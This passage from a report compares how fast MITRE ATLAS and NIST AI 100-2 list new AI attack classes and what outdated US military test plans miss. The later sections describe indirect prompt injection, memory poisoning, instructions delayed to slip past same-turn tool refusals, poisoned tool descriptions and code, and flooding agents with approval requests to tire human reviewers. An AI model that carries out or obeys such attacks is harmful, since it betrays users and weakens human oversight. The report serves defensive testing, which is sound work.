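For NIST, the table gives only the delay from the first description, because NIST AI 100-2 draws mainly on research papers. The last three delays have not ended, so they are counted up to October 2026. The table leaves out SesameOp, which is outside the report's subject because it hides commands in an AI service's traffic without attacking a model.

| Attack class | First description | First in NIST AI 100-2 | Delay in months |
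| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Sep 2022 | Mar 2023, in a brief mention | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Feb 2023 | Jan 2024 | 11 |
| Self-replicating prompts | Feb 2023 | Jan 2024 | 11 |
| Poisoning of retrieval databases | Oct 2023 | Mar 2025, in the text only | 17 |
| Energy-latency attacks | Jun 2020 | Mar 2023 | 33 |
| Poisoned agent tools | Apr 2025 | No entry | At least 18 |
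| Invented software packages | Jun 2023 | No entry in the index | At least 40 |
| Agent memory poisoning | Feb 2023 | No entry | At least 44 |

The five finished delays range from six to 33 months, with a median of 11. The three unfinished delays have each lasted at least 18 months so far. Of all eight, the fourth-shortest is 17 months and the fifth-shortest is at least 18, so the overall median is at least 17.5 months.

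Invented software packages may not belong in the comparison, since the attacker exploits the model's mistakes without manipulating the model. Without them, the median is 17 months, so the result doesn't depend on this case.

NIST was sometimes faster than MITRE. NIST's March 2023 draft mentioned prompt injection seven months before ATLAS listed it, and its January 2024 edition covered self-replicating messages nine months before ATLAS did. ATLAS was three months ahead of NIST on indirect prompt injection. Both catalogs seem to have added retrieval database poisoning in March 2025.

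That is surprising for a catalog with so few editions, and it was partly luck. NIST published a draft six months after prompt injection got its name, and the comment period ran through most of 2023, when researchers were describing many of the first attacks on chatbots. An attack described in April 2025, just after the latest edition, can't appear in the catalog until NIST publishes another.

The standard for prompt injection is also generous. The 2023 draft mentioned the attack but included little about how to test for it. If only a dedicated section counts, NIST's delay was 16 months, three months longer than MITRE's. Because the sample is so small, that one change would raise the median of the finished delays from 11 months to 16.

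NIST's publication schedule accounts for the entire 33-month delay for energy-latency attacks. The 2019 draft came out before anyone had described them, and NIST published nothing further on the subject until March 2023. Vassilev and colleagues named the attacks in that month's edition.

The average wait of 6.5 months for the next edition is more than a third of NIST's median delay. For ATLAS, the average wait of 2.2 months is about a seventh of the median delay measured from the first description, and less than a fifth of the delay measured from the demonstration.

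### Which classes are missing from both?

At least three kinds of attack appear to have no entry of their own in either the July 2026 ATLAS file or the index of NIST AI 100-2.

The oldest is the attack on explanation tools, which auditors use to see which parts of an input led to a model's decision. In 2017, researchers showed that a small change to an image can alter the explanation while the model's answer stays the same. New versions are still being published nine years later, including one in the August 2026 papers discussed above. An analyst who relies on an image highlighted by an explanation tool to decide whether to trust a target identification could be misled even if the model passes every evasion test.

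Researchers described hardware fault attacks on neural networks in 2017. The attacker disturbs the memory of the computer running a model to change a few of the weights stored there. ATLAS has an entry for altered weights, which covers the result. But a team that followed the entry by checking the model file would find nothing wrong, because the weights change only in the running system.

In the third attack, published in March 2024, someone watching a chatbot's encrypted traffic infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the messages. NIST's index has an entry called Leaking Information from User Interactions, which arguably covers the outcome. The attacker needs no access to the model or its inputs, so a test that only sends prompts would never reveal the weakness.

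Adding these three as unfinished delays raises the ATLAS median from 16 to 18.5 months. This is only an illustration, because there is no complete list of attacks. The median could rise further with a more thorough search for missing classes, or stay at 16 months if the broader entries count as covering these three.

### Have delays shortened since 2025?

ATLAS probably lists widely publicized attacks faster than it used to. Of the seven attack classes whose best-known demonstration came before 2025, three entered ATLAS within 12 months. The two whose best-known demonstration came later took ten months and three months.

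MITRE also seems to draft entries quickly. Four entries in the July file, including Escape to Host, have a created-date of January 30, 2026, five days after the first of the OpenClaw cases and before the last two happened. However, three of the four have the label Enterprise and describe ordinary intrusion steps, which MITRE could adapt from ATT&CK instead of writing from scratch. The fourth, on turning the victim's own agent into a channel for the attacker's commands, is better evidence of fast drafting.

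The comparison is biased toward showing that delays have shortened, though. An attack described in April 2025 can be counted only if MITRE added it within 18 months, so the comparison leaves out any attacks from that period that will take longer. Two cases are also far too few to establish a trend.

MITRE is still adding older attacks. In the same March 30, 2026 batch as the energy entry, it drafted an entry on finding weak points in software built around language models, where a user's text can end up running as code. The entry cites a paper from September 2023, so if MITRE published it in April, the delay was about 31 months. Such entries make the catalog more complete but raise its average delay, so a rise in the average over the next year wouldn't necessarily mean that MITRE had slowed down.

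Cunningham and Dotter present monthly releases and rapid reports as ways to deliver updates faster. Monthly releases can cut the average delay by at most about two months, so most further improvement has to come from noticing attacks and writing entries sooner. The rapid reports may help with that for attacks that make the news. There is no sign yet of a similar improvement for attacks that appear only in research papers.

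NIST has not published a new edition of AI 100-2 since March 2025, so its delays can't have shortened since then. Every attack class that first appeared after that date is still missing from the catalog, and the delay for each continues to grow.

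## Which editions do military test plans rely on, and when are the plans reopened?

The main US defense rules on testing AI let whoever writes the test plan choose the attack catalog and edition. The manual on operational testing of AI names neither ATLAS nor NIST AI 100-2 and has its own short list of attacks. Programs update their plans when they reach a major decision or change substantially, and a new edition of a catalog doesn't count as either. A February 2026 manual comes closest to changing this by requiring testers to reassess a system's risks when new ways of attacking it appear.

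### What does the guidance cite?

According to *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a webinar for the Defense Department's testers, instructions and manuals set requirements, and guidebooks add detail. A catalog named in a manual would therefore carry more weight than one named in a guidebook.

The table shows the references that come closest to the two catalogs.

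| Document | Date | Closest reference | How it is cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual on operational testing of AI | December 2024 | Its own list of attacks | – |
| Guidebook on developmental testing of AI | February 2025 | NIST AI 100-1 and NIST AI 600-1 | Number and date |
| Guide to tailoring cybersecurity for AI | 2025 | NIST AI 100-1, in the introduction | Number and version |
| Manual on developmental cyber testing | February 2026 | National Vulnerability Database | Name only |

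NIST AI 100-1 is the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and managing the risks of AI, not an earlier edition of NIST AI 100-2. NIST AI 600-1 applies that framework to generative AI. A plan that cites only these two documents hasn't adopted the classification of attacks in NIST AI 100-2.

### The operational testing manual

Operational testing checks whether a system works for its intended users under realistic conditions. Live fire testing examines, among other things, how well a system survives an attack. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers both for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its live fire section requires testers to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

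The manual's glossary makes that list hard to use. It defines data poisoning and evasion as attacks, much as the catalogs do. But it defines interrogation as questioning an AI system and extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which are both ordinary uses of AI. A team would need another source, such as NIST AI 100-2, to learn that extraction can also mean stealing a model. The glossary doesn't define counter-AI techniques. The manual doesn't mention backdoors, though a team could reasonably count them as data poisoning.

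A list this broad goes out of date slowly, especially for the systems the manual covers. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, as most image classifiers do. NIST's list of attacks on such systems has hardly changed since 2023.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. A team testing a chatbot or an agent therefore has more reason to use one of the catalogs. The choice of edition also matters more, because most recent additions concern those systems.

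### The guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The guidebook's reference list includes other NIST reports by title, but not NIST AI 100-2 or ATLAS.

The guidebook defers cyber risks specific to AI to version 3.0 of the department's cyber testing guidebook. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, show that the cyber guidebook in turn defers them to an online Appendix M planned for August.

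That appendix is a likely place for advice on using ATLAS or NIST AI 100-2. Another is the Department of Defense's guide to tailoring cybersecurity for AI, which helps system owners choose protections. Testers may also see guidance that isn't public, because the cyber guidebook has an appendix on specialized assets that only people with department credentials can open.

The AI guidebook recommends one kind of test that doesn't depend on a list of attacks, an automated search for a model's worst failures that uses each result to choose the next input. Such a search could find a weakness that neither catalog describes. But it only covers the kinds of input it can change, so a search that alters images won't reveal what happens when someone tampers with the training data. The search tools also need an approved simulation of the system's surroundings.

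The guidebook also leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to future releases, and in June 2025 Jordan and Sparrow invited people to help with version 2. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out that September, so a team testing a drone that uses AI may have to combine advice from several documents.

### How a program writes its plan

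US military programs plan their tests in two layers. The test and evaluation master plan, or an equivalent called a test and evaluation strategy, sets out the aims and overall structure of the testing and the resources needed. Detailed plans for particular tests come under it.

The process is in the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), referred to below as the planning manual. It has four main steps:

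1. The program manager sets up a test team while still deciding how to acquire the system. For AI systems, the team must include AI experts.
2. The team assesses the risks to the mission and uses them to decide how much testing the system needs.
3. It writes the master plan in time to support requests for proposals, contracts and the program's first major decision.
4. Senior officials approve the plan.

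According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the military service approves a program's test plan. If the program is under special oversight, the plan also needs approval from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), or both.

A team can therefore choose an edition before the department has hired a developer. How much this matters depends on which plan names the attack techniques. If the master plan calls for tests against current threats and a detailed plan names the techniques shortly before each test, the edition may be only a few months old. If the master plan names the techniques itself, the edition could be years old by the time of testing.

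A contract can also require the developer to test against a particular edition, in which case the government may have to negotiate a change to have the developer use a newer one. Even without such a clause, the developer's choice of edition can affect operational testing, because DoD Manual 5000.101 encourages operational testers to use contractors' test results as well as their own.

Changing a detailed test plan takes some effort once officials have approved it. DOT&E's *Changes to Approved Operational Test Plans* (2012) required test agencies to complete every part of an approved plan, barring significant unforeseen circumstances, and to get DOT&E's agreement before running revised tests if they couldn't. The memo is old and doesn't deal with new threats, but a similar rule today would discourage a team from replacing an outdated attack with a newer one shortly before a test.

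### What makes a program reopen its plan?

The planning manual calls for updating test plans at each later acquisition or program decision, "as appropriate", and after any major program change. Its examples of major changes include changes to funding, acquisition and capability, but not new threats, although the list isn't meant to be complete.

For AI systems, Department of Defense rules in Manual 5000.101 add three requirements that could bring in new attacks:

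- The master plan must identify measures that will need re-evaluation as the system evolves and the threat environment changes.
- It must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or environment that may call for more testing.
- The program manager must set criteria for when to test the system again after it enters service.

Each program writes its own criteria. One could require a review after a new ATLAS release, while another could wait until the model's accuracy drops. Both would seem to comply with the manual.

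The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) goes further. (The Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.) This cyber manual, in force since February 25, 2026, lists 11 developments that can change a system's cyber risks and that testers must assess, as applicable. Seven concern the system, the equipment around it or its mission. The other four can occur when nothing about the system has changed:

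- new or evolving threat capabilities
- newly identified vulnerabilities
- new attack vectors
- new attacker tactics, techniques and procedures

The manual also applies to systems already in service when one of the 11 occurs. Taken literally, this means a newly published attack could send an unchanged system back for testing. In practice, a team might assess the new risk on paper and decide that no test is necessary. The Department of War's web page on cyber testing puts less emphasis on new attacks. For systems in service, it refers to "software, hardware, mission, or other changes".

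Test plans can also be reopened when officials decide whether to authorize a system to operate or connect to a network. The cyber manual requires testing before every such decision throughout the system's life. Repeating the original tests probably wouldn't be enough, because testers must use current threat intelligence and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

But current intelligence may not include a new attack class. For known weaknesses, the cyber manual directs testers to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which lists flaws in particular products. The database could include a flaw that lets attackers hijack one company's email assistant, for example, but it wouldn't usually have an entry for indirect prompt injection in general. The manual's chapters on responsibilities and general procedures don't mention ATLAS or NIST AI 100-2, which would fill this gap.

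The manual also covers only developmental testing, which has separate rules from operational and live fire testing. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a newer instruction has replaced the old one for operational and live fire tests, while the 2026 cyber manual still relies on the old one for developmental tests. A program could therefore repeat its cyber tests in response to a new attack without reopening the operational part of its plan.

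### How long do plans stand, compared with catalog editions?

The planning manual's general rule ties updates to events rather than dates, so a plan can last as long as the program goes without a major decision or change. The department's time limits for programs give a rough idea of how long that could be. When the manual came out in December 2024, the rules aimed to field urgent purchases in under two years and "middle tier" purchases, which move faster than normal ones, within five. Software programs had to deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Large weapons programs often take longer than five years. These periods apply to programs, and a plan may need several updates within one of them.

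The table compares three possible intervals between plan updates with the old and new ATLAS schedules and with the 15-month gap between NIST's final editions. The last column again assumes that timing is random and that each plan update uses the newest edition.

| Time between plan updates | ATLAS releases, one every three months | ATLAS releases, monthly | NIST editions | Average extra wait for a newly listed attack |
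| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 4 | 12 | 0 or 1 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 8 | 24 | 1 or 2 | 12 months |
| 5 years | 20 | 60 | 4 | 30 months |

For a team that relies on ATLAS, the plan's own schedule usually adds more delay than the catalog's. Even with yearly updates, a newly listed attack waits six months on average to enter the plan, compared with the 2.2 months that it would have waited for an ATLAS release. With updates every two years, a typical new attack class would enter the plan about 28 months after its first public description: roughly 16 months to get into ATLAS and another 12 to get from there into the plan. (This is only approximate, because it adds a median to an average.)

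A test plan updated every year would rarely miss an edition of NIST AI 100-2, so updating it more often would gain little unless NIST also published more often.

For example, a team that finished its plan in January 2025 with the newest edition of each catalog would have used the October 2024 release of ATLAS and the January 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2. Since then, ATLAS has had ten known releases and NIST has published one new edition. If the program has had no reason to reopen the plan, the plan still relies on editions that are now 24 and 33 months old.

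### How to tell which edition a plan used

The guidance doesn't establish which editions military programs use. Finding out would require looking at the plans or at an audit of them. The rules support only a guess that a plan relies on an edition available when its list of attacks was written.

If a plan doesn't name its edition, the approval date is only a rough guide, because the team wrote the plan earlier. A plan approved in April 2025 could easily use NIST's January 2024 edition, since the March 2025 edition had been out for only a few weeks. The plan's vocabulary may be a better guide. ATLAS names containing "ML" suggest a release before April 2025, and maturity levels suggest one from September 2025 or later. "Abuse" as an attacker's goal suggests NIST's January 2024 edition, while "misuse" or NIST attack numbers suggest the March 2025 edition.

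These clues show how old the list of attacks is. The list may be older than the rest of the plan if the team copied it from an earlier program.

A plan that cites the "current version" of a catalog doesn't go out of date in this way, but it is harder to check afterward. Two teams could follow the same plan six months apart and test against different attacks. Unless each team records the edition in its test report, later readers won't know whether an attack the team didn't test was in the catalog at the time.

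## What does a test plan built on an older edition miss?

A test plan from January 2024 would now miss about five tests for an image classifier and about 13 for an assistant that acts through software tools. A plan from September 2025 would miss one and five, respectively. The gap between the classifier and the assistant is smaller in tests than in catalog entries, because many of the new entries describe parts of the same attack.

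### The example systems and plans

Both systems are hypothetical. The classifier recognizes vehicles in aerial photos. A contractor trained it, starting from a publicly available model, and delivers it in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The assistant is a language model that a headquarters staff uses. It searches a store of documents, retains information between sessions, takes part in group conversations, and can send email and edit files.

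Both teams based their plans on NIST's January 2024 edition (E2023) and the ATLAS release of the same month. They have had no reason to revisit the plans and are testing now, in October 2026. For comparison, suppose two other teams wrote plans for the same systems at the end of September 2025, using NIST's March 2025 edition and ATLAS 5.0.0.

### What was in ATLAS in January 2024?

ATLAS had 91 techniques and sub-techniques in October 2024. Nine of them were probably added after January, when the total would have been 82. MITRE's July 2026 file gives creation dates after January 2024 for eight of the nine. The ninth, Publish Poisoned Models, has a higher ID number than any entry from the October 2023 update.

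Working back from the July 2026 file gives the same answer. Of its 178 entries, 81 have created-dates up to January 2024, and Publish Poisoned Datasets, which has since become part of another entry, makes 82. (This is only a partial check, because both counts use the created-dates.)

The other 97 entries in the July file have later dates. Three of them only regroup older material under the heading Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which leaves 94 new ones. That count may be slightly high, because a late-2024 copy of the techniques from MITRE already includes Physical Countermeasures and Malicious Package, which the July file dates to March 12, 2025. If all eight entries with doubtful dates were already out in January 2024, only 86 are new.

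For the September 2025 plans, the same method gives 47 new entries. That count excludes Triggered, which MITRE released in version 5.0.0 even though its created-date is later.

The figure of 47 is less certain than the one for January 2024. The created-dates imply that version 5.0.0 had about 130 entries, but the release notes give 112. If the notes are right, about 18 entries came out later than their dates suggest, and the team would miss about 65 entries instead of 47.

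The dates fit better with Vectra AI's count of 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, since they imply 75 techniques in September and nine more by early November. If that count is right, ATLAS gained about 48 entries between September 2025 and August 2026, rather than the 66 calculated from the published totals.

### How many entries are missing for each kind of system?

The table sorts the new entries by the labels in the July 2026 file.

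| Label | Missing from a January 2024 plan | Missing from a September 2025 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive AI only | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive AI and Enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive, Generative and Agentic AI | 12 | 7 |
| Generative and Agentic AI | 26 | 4 |
| Agentic AI only | 26 | 17 |
| Enterprise only | 28 | 17 |
| Total | 94 | 47 |

The classifier team's January 2024 plan lacks 14 of the entries now labeled Predictive AI, or 21%. The assistant team's plan from the same date lacks 64 of the entries now labeled Generative or Agentic, or 55%. For the September 2025 plans, the shares are 13% for the classifier team and 24% for the assistant team. All four percentages exclude the three regrouped entries.

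None of these teams could have sorted the catalog by kind of system when it wrote its plan. Version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, from November 2025, labels techniques by maturity but not by kind of system.

The counts also leave out new material inside old entries. For example, AML.T0018.001 has a 2021 creation date. In the late-2024 copy it was called Inject Payload and covered code that is hidden in a model file and takes over when a trigger appears. It is now called Modify AI Model Architecture, and its listed effects include making a model unable to predict certain classes. For the classifier, that could mean never reporting one type of vehicle.

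A similar case affects the assistant. ATLAS has long had an entry on flooding an AI system with junk data so that analysts waste time on false detections. MITRE has added a sentence to it about flooding an agent with actions that need human approval. To test this, the team would have to measure how carefully people review the assistant's requests when there are too many.

There is no quick way to find all such changes. Nearly every old entry in the July file has a modification date of May 27, 2026 or later, so the dates don't show whether an edit added a new attack or fixed a typo.

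### When does a missing entry mean a missing test?

A missing entry can affect a test in different ways:

- The older edition may have nothing that describes the attack. Such an attack is unnamed.
- The older edition may have an entry that covers the attack if read literally, but a tester who followed that entry would run a different test. Such an attack is named too broadly.
- A competent tester might run the test anyway, because of experience with other systems or because an older entry leads to the same test. Such an attack is missing on paper only.

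We can only guess whether a tester would have tried an attack that the plan leaves out, and it depends partly on the work involved. Someone who has heard of memory poisoning can try it on the assistant in an afternoon. A test with a malicious tool is harder to improvise, because somebody has to build the tool and get permission to connect it to a military system. If the plan doesn't provide for that, a good tester may know about the attack and still be unable to test it.

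### The image classifier

Only two of the 94 new entries have the Predictive AI label but not both of the other AI labels, and neither is much use to this team. Generate Deepfakes covers synthetic faces and voices that can fool identity checks. Web Session Cookie covers logging in with a stolen browser cookie. Its Predictive AI label is probably a mistake, because it describes things like chat histories and agent control panels, and its parent entry has the Enterprise label.

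The entries for evasion itself (Evade AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data and its five sub-techniques) all date from 2021. NIST's list of attacks on predictive AI has also hardly changed. The January 2024 team would therefore still test the classifier with altered vehicles and include poisoned training data, backdoors and model extraction in its plan.

The tests it would miss are mostly about the equipment and software around the model:

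- Physical Countermeasures includes lights and laser pointers aimed at the sensor, as well as disguises, decoys and printed patterns. The team would shine a light at the camera and count how many vehicles the classifier misses.
- Discover AI Model Outputs covers information that the system doesn't need to show, such as class scores in logs or replies. The team would check what the classifier reveals, because an attacker can use scores to develop an evasion attack.
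- Corrupt AI Model covers files damaged on purpose so that a security scanner can't read them, although the malicious code inside may still run. The team would give the scanner an unreadable file and see whether the system rejects it.
- AI Supply Chain Rug Pull covers a supplier that publishes a harmless version, gains users and then sends out a malicious update. The team would repeat its acceptance tests after an update.
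- Container Registry covers an attacker who replaces an approved container with an altered one of the same name. The team would try to install an altered container.

All but the last were already named in January 2024, but too broadly. For example, Physical Environment Access covered interference with the scene or the collection of data. A team could easily read that as a reason to alter the vehicles and not think of the camera. Similarly, an entry on unsafe model files would lead a team to check that the scanner catches a known malicious file, but the scanner might pass that test and still let through files it can't open.

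Container Registry had no close equivalent in the older edition, but an ordinary computer-security team would probably check for it. Military testers knew about decoys and camouflage long before AI, so they would cover that half of Physical Countermeasures even if the plan omits it. The unreadable file is probably the most worrying omission, since MITRE grades the technique as realized.

Most of the other entries with the Predictive AI label repeat something the team already had. For example, Resource-Intensive Queries has a creation date of March 2026, but NIST's January 2024 edition already covered inputs that waste energy. The late-2024 ATLAS copy also mentions them under Cost Harvesting.

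A classifier team working from the September 2025 editions would miss only the test of later updates. Those editions lack nine entries labeled Predictive AI, but apart from that test, the missing entries either repeat older ones or concern things this classifier doesn't have.

An up-to-date edition wouldn't necessarily solve the classifier team's problem, though. MITRE labels Physical Countermeasures as Enterprise, so a team that filtered the July 2026 file for predictive AI would miss it. Both catalogs still lack separate entries for some attacks, such as hardware fault attacks and attacks on explanation tools. The classifier team loses little by using an old edition, partly because the new editions have added so little about classifiers. That could mean the old list was nearly complete or that few people are proposing attacks on military sensors.

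### The staff assistant

Twelve of the 64 entries missing from the assistant's test plan also apply to classifiers. They add three of the tests described above: the unreadable file, the malicious update and the replaced container.

The other 52 are specific to generative or agentic systems, but covering them would take fewer than 52 tests. At least 14 describe scouting and preparation, such as finding out which tools an assistant has. Another seven concern poisoned tools at different stages, such as when the attacker publishes the tool, when it enters the victim's supply chain, and when the agent calls it. Six more cover ways to collect data or passwords through the assistant, and a few tests could check most of those.

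The table lists the ten tests that seem most clearly missing from the January 2024 plan. The third column is a judgment about a good team that follows the field.

| Test | Closest entry in January 2024 | Would a good team try it anyway? | In the September 2025 editions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text that the assistant saves to memory | Indirect prompt injection | Probably | Yes |
| One person's message that changes how the assistant treats others in a group | Prompt injection | Possibly | Yes |
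| A planted document that comes up in a particular search | Indirect prompt injection | Probably | Yes |
| A document that contains a false second document | Indirect prompt injection | Unlikely | Yes |
| Instructions that take effect later | Prompt injection | Possibly | Yes |
| Altered settings that remove human approval | None | Possibly | Yes |
| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | Indirect prompt injection | Unlikely | Only broadly |
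| Hidden behavior in a tool's code | Compromised AI software | Unlikely | Only broadly |
| Hostile results from a malicious tool | Indirect prompt injection | Possibly | Only broadly |
| Altered templates packaged with the model | None | Unlikely | Only broadly |

Eight of the ten were named too broadly, and seven of those eight are forms of indirect prompt injection, or ordinary prompt injection with a different route or timing. Only altered settings and altered templates had no close equivalent. So the January 2024 team's plan did cover the basic mechanism. The team would put hostile instructions in a document, ask the assistant to summarize it and check whether the assistant followed them.

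An assistant with a memory might pass that test by producing a good summary, yet still save the hostile instruction for later. To find this weakness, the tester has to end the session, start a new one and give the assistant an unrelated task.

Timing can also hide a weakness within a single session. According to MITRE, some agents refuse to use certain tools in the same turn that they read untrusted text. An attacker can get around this by telling the agent to wait for the next request or a particular word. A tester who stops after the first reply would conclude that the protection works.

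An attacker can also create a false second document by writing part of an ordinary document so that the model treats that part as a separate search result, perhaps with its own title and author. Nobody can find or delete the false document in the store, because it exists only as text inside the real one. A tester might plant one and check whether the assistant cites it as a real source, which would matter to staff who rely on the assistant's citations to decide what to believe.

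### Poisoned tools need several tests

A team working from the September 2025 edition has most of what it needs, but its most important gap is poisoned tools. They account for seven of the 21 missing entries specific to generative or agentic systems. In the July 2026 file, MITRE separates three places where an attacker can tamper with a tool, and a team that tests one learns little about the others.

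An attacker can hide instructions in the description that tells the model what a tool does. The model often reads the descriptions of all its connected tools together, so a malicious description can affect how the assistant uses a different, trusted tool, even if the assistant never calls the malicious one. A tester would need to connect the malicious tool, leave it unused and look for changes in the assistant's behavior.

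The attacker can also change the tool's code. An email tool might send the right message to the right person and secretly copy it to someone else. The model doesn't have to follow any hostile instruction, so an assistant that resists every prompt injection would still leak the email. The tester has to compare what the tool was supposed to do with what it did, for example by checking the mail server.

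Finally, the tool can return hostile text as its result. This is the closest to what the September 2025 editions cover, because NIST's March 2025 edition mentions AgentDojo, whose tests use hostile tool results. A team that followed up that reference would probably run a similar test.

A team writing its test plan in September 2025 could have known about poisoned tools, because Invariant Labs had described them that April. It would have missed the attack only if it assumed that ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 were complete.

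### How much do the assistant's missing tests matter?

If the assistant fails the basic test for indirect prompt injection, the missing tests don't change the main result much. The team already knows that a hostile document can take control of the assistant and that the flaw needs fixing. The missing tests would only show how much damage could follow, such as whether the attacker's control lasts into the next session.

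The missing tests matter more if the assistant passes, because staff may then start using it with weaknesses nobody has looked for. An old edition is therefore probably most misleading for a well-defended assistant, since its developers likely designed the defenses around the same well-known attacks the plan includes.

How much an older plan misses also depends on what the assistant can do. Most of the ten tests in the table wouldn't apply to an assistant without memory, group conversations or outside tools. If a January 2024 plan covered a simple chatbot and the developer added these features later, the plan's age would matter less than the changes to the system.

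### Ordinary computer intrusion

The 28 entries with only the Enterprise label apply to both systems, at least in principle. They include stealing passwords from a computer's memory and breaking out of a container. In the July 2026 file, 19 of the 28 link to an equivalent entry in ATT&CK. Of the 17 missing from the September 2025 plan, 14 have such a link.

Most of these missing entries are probably tested anyway, because a military system normally goes through cyber testing as well. But the AI team and the cyber team may each assume that the other is covering an entry. For example, Drive-by Compromise has the Enterprise label and a link to ATT&CK, where it concerns people who visit a malicious website. The ATLAS version adds AI agents that read such a website on a user's behalf. A cyber team that worked from ATT&CK would test the browser but not the AI agent.

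### Do open-ended tests find more than catalog-based ones?

No published study appears to have compared a team testing an AI system from a catalog with a team testing the same system without one. Indirect evidence suggests open-ended testing finds things that a catalog lacks, but it doesn't establish how often.

MITRE grades the maturity of 40 of the 52 new entries specific to generative or agentic systems as demonstrated, nine as realized and three as feasible. So somebody has made 49 of these techniques work in practice, beyond academic research. In many cases that happened before ATLAS listed the technique, so people were finding these weaknesses without an entry to guide them.

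This evidence is biased, however. Many attacks enter ATLAS because someone demonstrated them successfully, so it would contain plenty of them even if most open-ended tests found nothing new. It has no record of red teams that spent two weeks on a system and missed something obvious.

In the four OpenClaw cases from early 2026, much of what the researchers did matched existing ATLAS entries, although as far as is known they were not working from ATLAS. MITRE wrote seven new techniques for the rest. A team using the previous release would have had a fair number of the right tests but missed some. Because these cases attracted attention, they may have been more inventive than a typical test.

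The best evidence on classifiers comes from Tramèr and others, who got past 13 published defenses. All of their attacks were forms of evasion, so a newer catalog would not have helped. They succeeded because of how hard they worked on each defense, and listing more attacks in a test plan can't guarantee that effort.

Catalog-based tests have advantages that this evidence doesn't measure. A list helps testers remember dull checks, such as whether a scanner rejects a file it can't read, and makes results from different systems easier to compare. Two teams could measure some of these advantages by testing the same assistant for the same number of days, one with an old edition of ATLAS and the other without any list. The most useful result would be the weaknesses that only one team found.

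## Would more frequent revision make test plans better?

More frequent revision would help a little, mostly for teams that test agents and update their plans often. If ATLAS came out monthly instead of about every three months, a new attack would enter the catalog 1.7 months sooner on average. A team that updates its plan every six months instead of every year picks up new attacks three months sooner. Neither change makes the tests more thorough.

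### The case for speed

Attacks on agents can go from first description to real use within months. Attackers used poisoned agent tools five months after the attack was first described, and ATLAS probably listed it five months after that.

John Sotiropoulos made this argument when the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, released its first list of risks for agents, saying "Our response must match the pace of innovation" (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). *How CISA funding cuts will impact your dependence on MITRE ATT&CK*, a blog post by the security company Delinea, warns that a catalog of attacker behavior will trail attackers by months or years if it evolves too slowly.

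Some attacks take longer. Microsoft reported a real case of malware commands being relayed through an AI service 27 months after an example was published.

The strongest argument against more frequent revision is that the release schedule causes only a small part of the delay. The table adds the average wait for the next plan update to the 16 months that a typical new attack class took to enter ATLAS. It assumes that MITRE takes as long as before to notice an attack and write the entry.

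| ATLAS releases | Plan updates | Time from first description to test plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About every three months | Yearly | 22 months |
| Monthly | Yearly | 20 months |
| About every three months | Every six months | 19 months |
| Monthly | Every six months | 17 months |

These figures are rough because they add averages to a median. Even if monthly releases save less time, a good argument for them is that MITRE does the work once and every user benefits, whereas each program has to update its own plan.

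NIST has more to gain from frequent revision. If it published AI 100-2 every three months, the average wait for an edition would fall from 6.5 months to 1.5. But AI 100-2 reviews the defenses against each major class of attack, and NIST probably couldn't repeat that review four times a year. An easier option would be to list new attack classes on the report's publication page, where NIST already posts corrections, and leave the full discussion for the next edition.

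### The case for stability

Test results are comparable only if the tests stay the same. Suppose a system resists 18 of 20 attacks one year. The developer then fixes the weakness behind one of the two successful attacks, and the next year the testers add five attacks from a newer edition. The system resists 19 of the original 20 but only one of the new five. Its score drops from 90% to 80%, although it did better on the original attacks.

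This is a reason to keep some tests fixed, but not the whole catalog. The team can repeat the original 20 tests every year and report the new ones separately. The drawback is that the team spends time on old tests, some of which will have become too easy to be informative.

Hurried entries may also rest on thin evidence. MITRE published its rapid report on OpenClaw, for example, before its analysts had worked out defenses for three of the techniques. But a slower catalog can get things wrong too. In October 2026, MITRE restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in a 2022 version of ATT&CK.

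Wrongly including an attack in a test plan usually does less harm than wrongly leaving one out, because an unnecessary test wastes some time, while a missing test can leave a serious weakness in a system that people are using. Teams can also use ATLAS's maturity levels to put poorly supported techniques last. The case for more frequent revision is weaker if new entries are added so fast that testing them leaves too little time for more important tests.

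The third argument for stability is that every release makes work for users. The best evidence on this comes from ATT&CK.

### What ATT&CK's releases cost its users

Since October 2020, every main release of ATT&CK has come out in April or October, according to MITRE's version history. A new entry finished at a random time waits about three months on average, compared with 2.2 months for ATLAS between 2023 and 2025. But users can plan for the releases because they come in the same months each year. MITRE also keeps browsable copies of every version since October 2018, and the smaller releases in between mostly correct errors.

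Version 19, released on April 28, 2026, was unusually disruptive. MITRE split Defense Evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection, into Stealth, for hiding an attack, and Defense Impairment, for disabling the defenses.

MITRE gave users a lot of help. In March it explained the reasons for the split, and with the release it published transition advice and two lists of changes, one for people and one for software. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* also describes a crosswalk file listing the techniques MITRE had moved, merged or withdrawn. Most techniques kept their identifiers.

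Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains the change to customers who use its software to detect intrusions. Elastic updated its own detection rules automatically, but customers had to manually update the rules they had written. For many of these rules, they had to decide whether the detected behavior was an attempt to hide or to disable something. The software no longer offers version 18 for new or edited rules.

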